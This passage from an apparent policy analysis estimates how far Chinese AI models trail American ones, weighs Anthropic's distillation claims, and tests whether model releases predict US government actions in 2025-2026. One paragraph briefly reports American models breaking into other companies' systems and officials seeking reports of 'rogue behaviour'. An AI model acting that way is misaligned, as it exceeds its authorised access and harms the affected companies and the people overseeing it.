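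All these comparisons leave out models that labs have not released. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If an American lab holds a model back for three months, a Chinese lab that seems two months behind is about five months behind. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume they do not.

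Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", because in March Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Business Today (2026). This is consistent with Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap for the same period, since four months of progress may raise a score on a particular test by only a few per cent.

In hacking, the gap is how long defenders have to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them. UK AISI calls this "preparation time". Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the institute estimated it at four to seven months.

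| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
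| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public American models, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |

### How much do Chinese labs copy?

Chinese labs have stayed this close with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Anthropic says Chinese labs have kept up through distillation.

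In July 2026 Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said that "virtually all" of China's leading labs were distilling models from Anthropic and its American competitors. He put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation, according to Seth. A lead of that size is far shorter than the "many years" Amodei reportedly claimed in January, and too short to cover the extra year or two he later hoped to gain by slowing down.

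As evidence, Chhabra said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts used for distillation every week. That suggests an enormous effort to collect Claude's answers, although the same people may open new accounts as fast as Anthropic closes them. The number of closures does not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim.

The dispute over distillation grew in the autumn. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes an intervention by the NSA, CISA and the FBI, further complaints from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its measures against distillation. It calls distillation an accusation that companies like Anthropic make from the moral high ground.

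After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese labs released little of note for about two months, which many people took as proof that they could not advance without copying. The columnist reasonably replies to the claim that Chinese labs depend entirely on distillation by pointing out that Kimi K3.1 Pro then came close to the best American models. But Moonshot may have collected useful answers before the defences improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro also did much worse on the new private tests, as a model that had copied a narrow range of skills might.

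The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. American models refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a lab that trains on their answers would find few good examples to learn from. Interconnects discusses other explanations for Chinese labs' success, such as how quickly they release their models.

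Chip controls address distillation only indirectly, because a Chinese lab can collect an American model's answers through ordinary accounts. If officials mainly wanted to stop distillation, identity checks and limits on suspicious accounts would help more. The government could require these of every American lab, and that pressure would be clearly tied to China, but none of its major acts towards the labs has included such a requirement.

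### A timing test for Chinese releases

If Chinese progress drives pressure on American labs, pressure should follow Chinese releases more often than relief does. The table below covers seven Chinese releases: DeepSeek R1, the five later models that CAISI evaluated individually, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led open-weight models in December 2026. Officials probably knew about the models that CAISI tested, which is why the table includes them.

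The test compares these releases with 17 major acts by the president or federal agencies between January 2025 and early December 2026. Seven of the acts put pressure on American labs, seven eased it, and three restricted Chinese companies' access to American technology. The table lists each act that came within 60 days of a release and gives the number of days between them when both dates are known.

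| Chinese release | Pressure on American labs | Relief for American labs | Measures against Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | None | Repeal of Biden's order (same day); order on American AI dominance (3) | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | None | Order against state AI laws | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | Order on voluntary reviews (39); export controls on Anthropic (49) | Cancelled signing (27) | None |
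| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | Reported request about GPT-5.6 (9) | End of the export controls (14) | None |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | None | Trump's refusal to slow AI (59) | None |
| GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 | Voluntary accord (46); Super Intelligence Force (51) | Trump's refusal to slow AI (30) | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October 2026 | The NSA's reported request on code-breaking | None | Rule on rented chips (24) |

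Six of the seven acts of pressure and six of the seven acts of relief came within 60 days after a Chinese release. This test therefore does not show whether Chinese releases, if they had any effect, led the government to put more pressure on American labs or to relieve it.

The sample is small, and Chinese releases in 2026 came so close together that almost any US action would have followed one within 60 days. Only nine days between 24 April and 8 December fell outside these 60-day periods, so a date chosen at random from that range had a 96% chance of falling within one.

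The results also depend on which models the table includes. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 27 February 2026 is the only act of pressure that does not follow a release in the table. It would follow two if the table included Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January, and Z.ai's GLM-5, released on 11 February, but nothing in the court record connects the blacklisting with either release.

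Only one measure against Chinese companies, the November rule on rented chips, came within 60 days of a Chinese model release, even though such measures should track Chinese progress most closely. Commerce restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, more than 70 days after R1 was released. In the weeks after Kimi K2 Thinking was released, the administration eased restrictions by suspending its wider trade blacklist and approving H200 sales to China.

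R1's release cannot explain Trump's repeal of Biden's testing order, even though both happened on the same day, the closest match in the table. Trump had promised the repeal during the 2024 campaign, before R1 was public.

### The same test for American releases

The comparison for American labs uses nine models. Six set a new record on Epoch's index between November 2025 and April 2026. The other three are Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which Raschka uses to mark the American lead after April. The government took 12 of the 17 acts after the earliest of these releases, and all 12 came within 60 days of a release. This is weak evidence of a link, because 92% of the days in that period fell within 60 days of an American release.

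In each of these four cases, US officials were responding to something an American model had done or could do. The June export controls and the reported request to OpenAI concerned specific new American models. The June order on testing followed Mythos Preview, and the Super Intelligence Force asked for reports of rogue behaviour after American models had broken into other companies' systems.

The blacklisting is an exception, since the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's contract terms rather than to a new ability. The September accord is also harder to link to a single model, because it covered six companies and came shortly before an election.

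This makes it unlikely that particular Chinese releases triggered the main acts of pressure. Officials could still have a steady concern about China that affects every decision without making them react to any one model. They may also respond to intelligence about Chinese models that the public has not seen. In either case, Chinese release dates would not reliably predict when officials act.

### When officials cited China's progress

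Sacks cited DeepSeek to defend the repeal of Biden's order. This is one of the clearest statements linking a Chinese model to policy on American labs, but the repeal he was defending reduced government pressure on those labs.

In June 2026 Sacks estimated that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, according to Axios. The May draft of the testing order included a 90-day wait before release. If that wait had delayed American progress by the full 90 days, it would have taken up a third to a half of the lead. On the same assumption, the 30-day wait in the final order would have taken up a ninth to a sixth. Such a small lead makes it more plausible that Sacks's reported objection to the draft was sincere, even though labs could have kept using their models for research during the wait.

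GLM-5.2 may have helped end the export controls on Anthropic. It appeared four days into the shutdown of Fable 5, and anyone could download it, including people who could no longer use Anthropic's models. One security researcher told Axios that limiting access to the best American systems could leave defenders less able to anticipate threats. That disadvantage would have become more obvious as Chinese models improved.

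However, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic had built a fix for the jailbreak and promised closer cooperation, and neither condition involved GLM-5.2. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than two weeks later, although officials may have seen early results.

The government has much less power over Chinese models than over American ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the voluntary reviews so far do not cover open-source models. CAISI tests Chinese models but cannot delay them. An American lab may therefore have to wait while a Chinese competitor releases a weaker model immediately. Officials who worry about hackers could accept the wait because it gives defenders time to prepare for similar abilities in models that anyone can download, but those who worry mainly about losing the lead have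 reason to keep it short.
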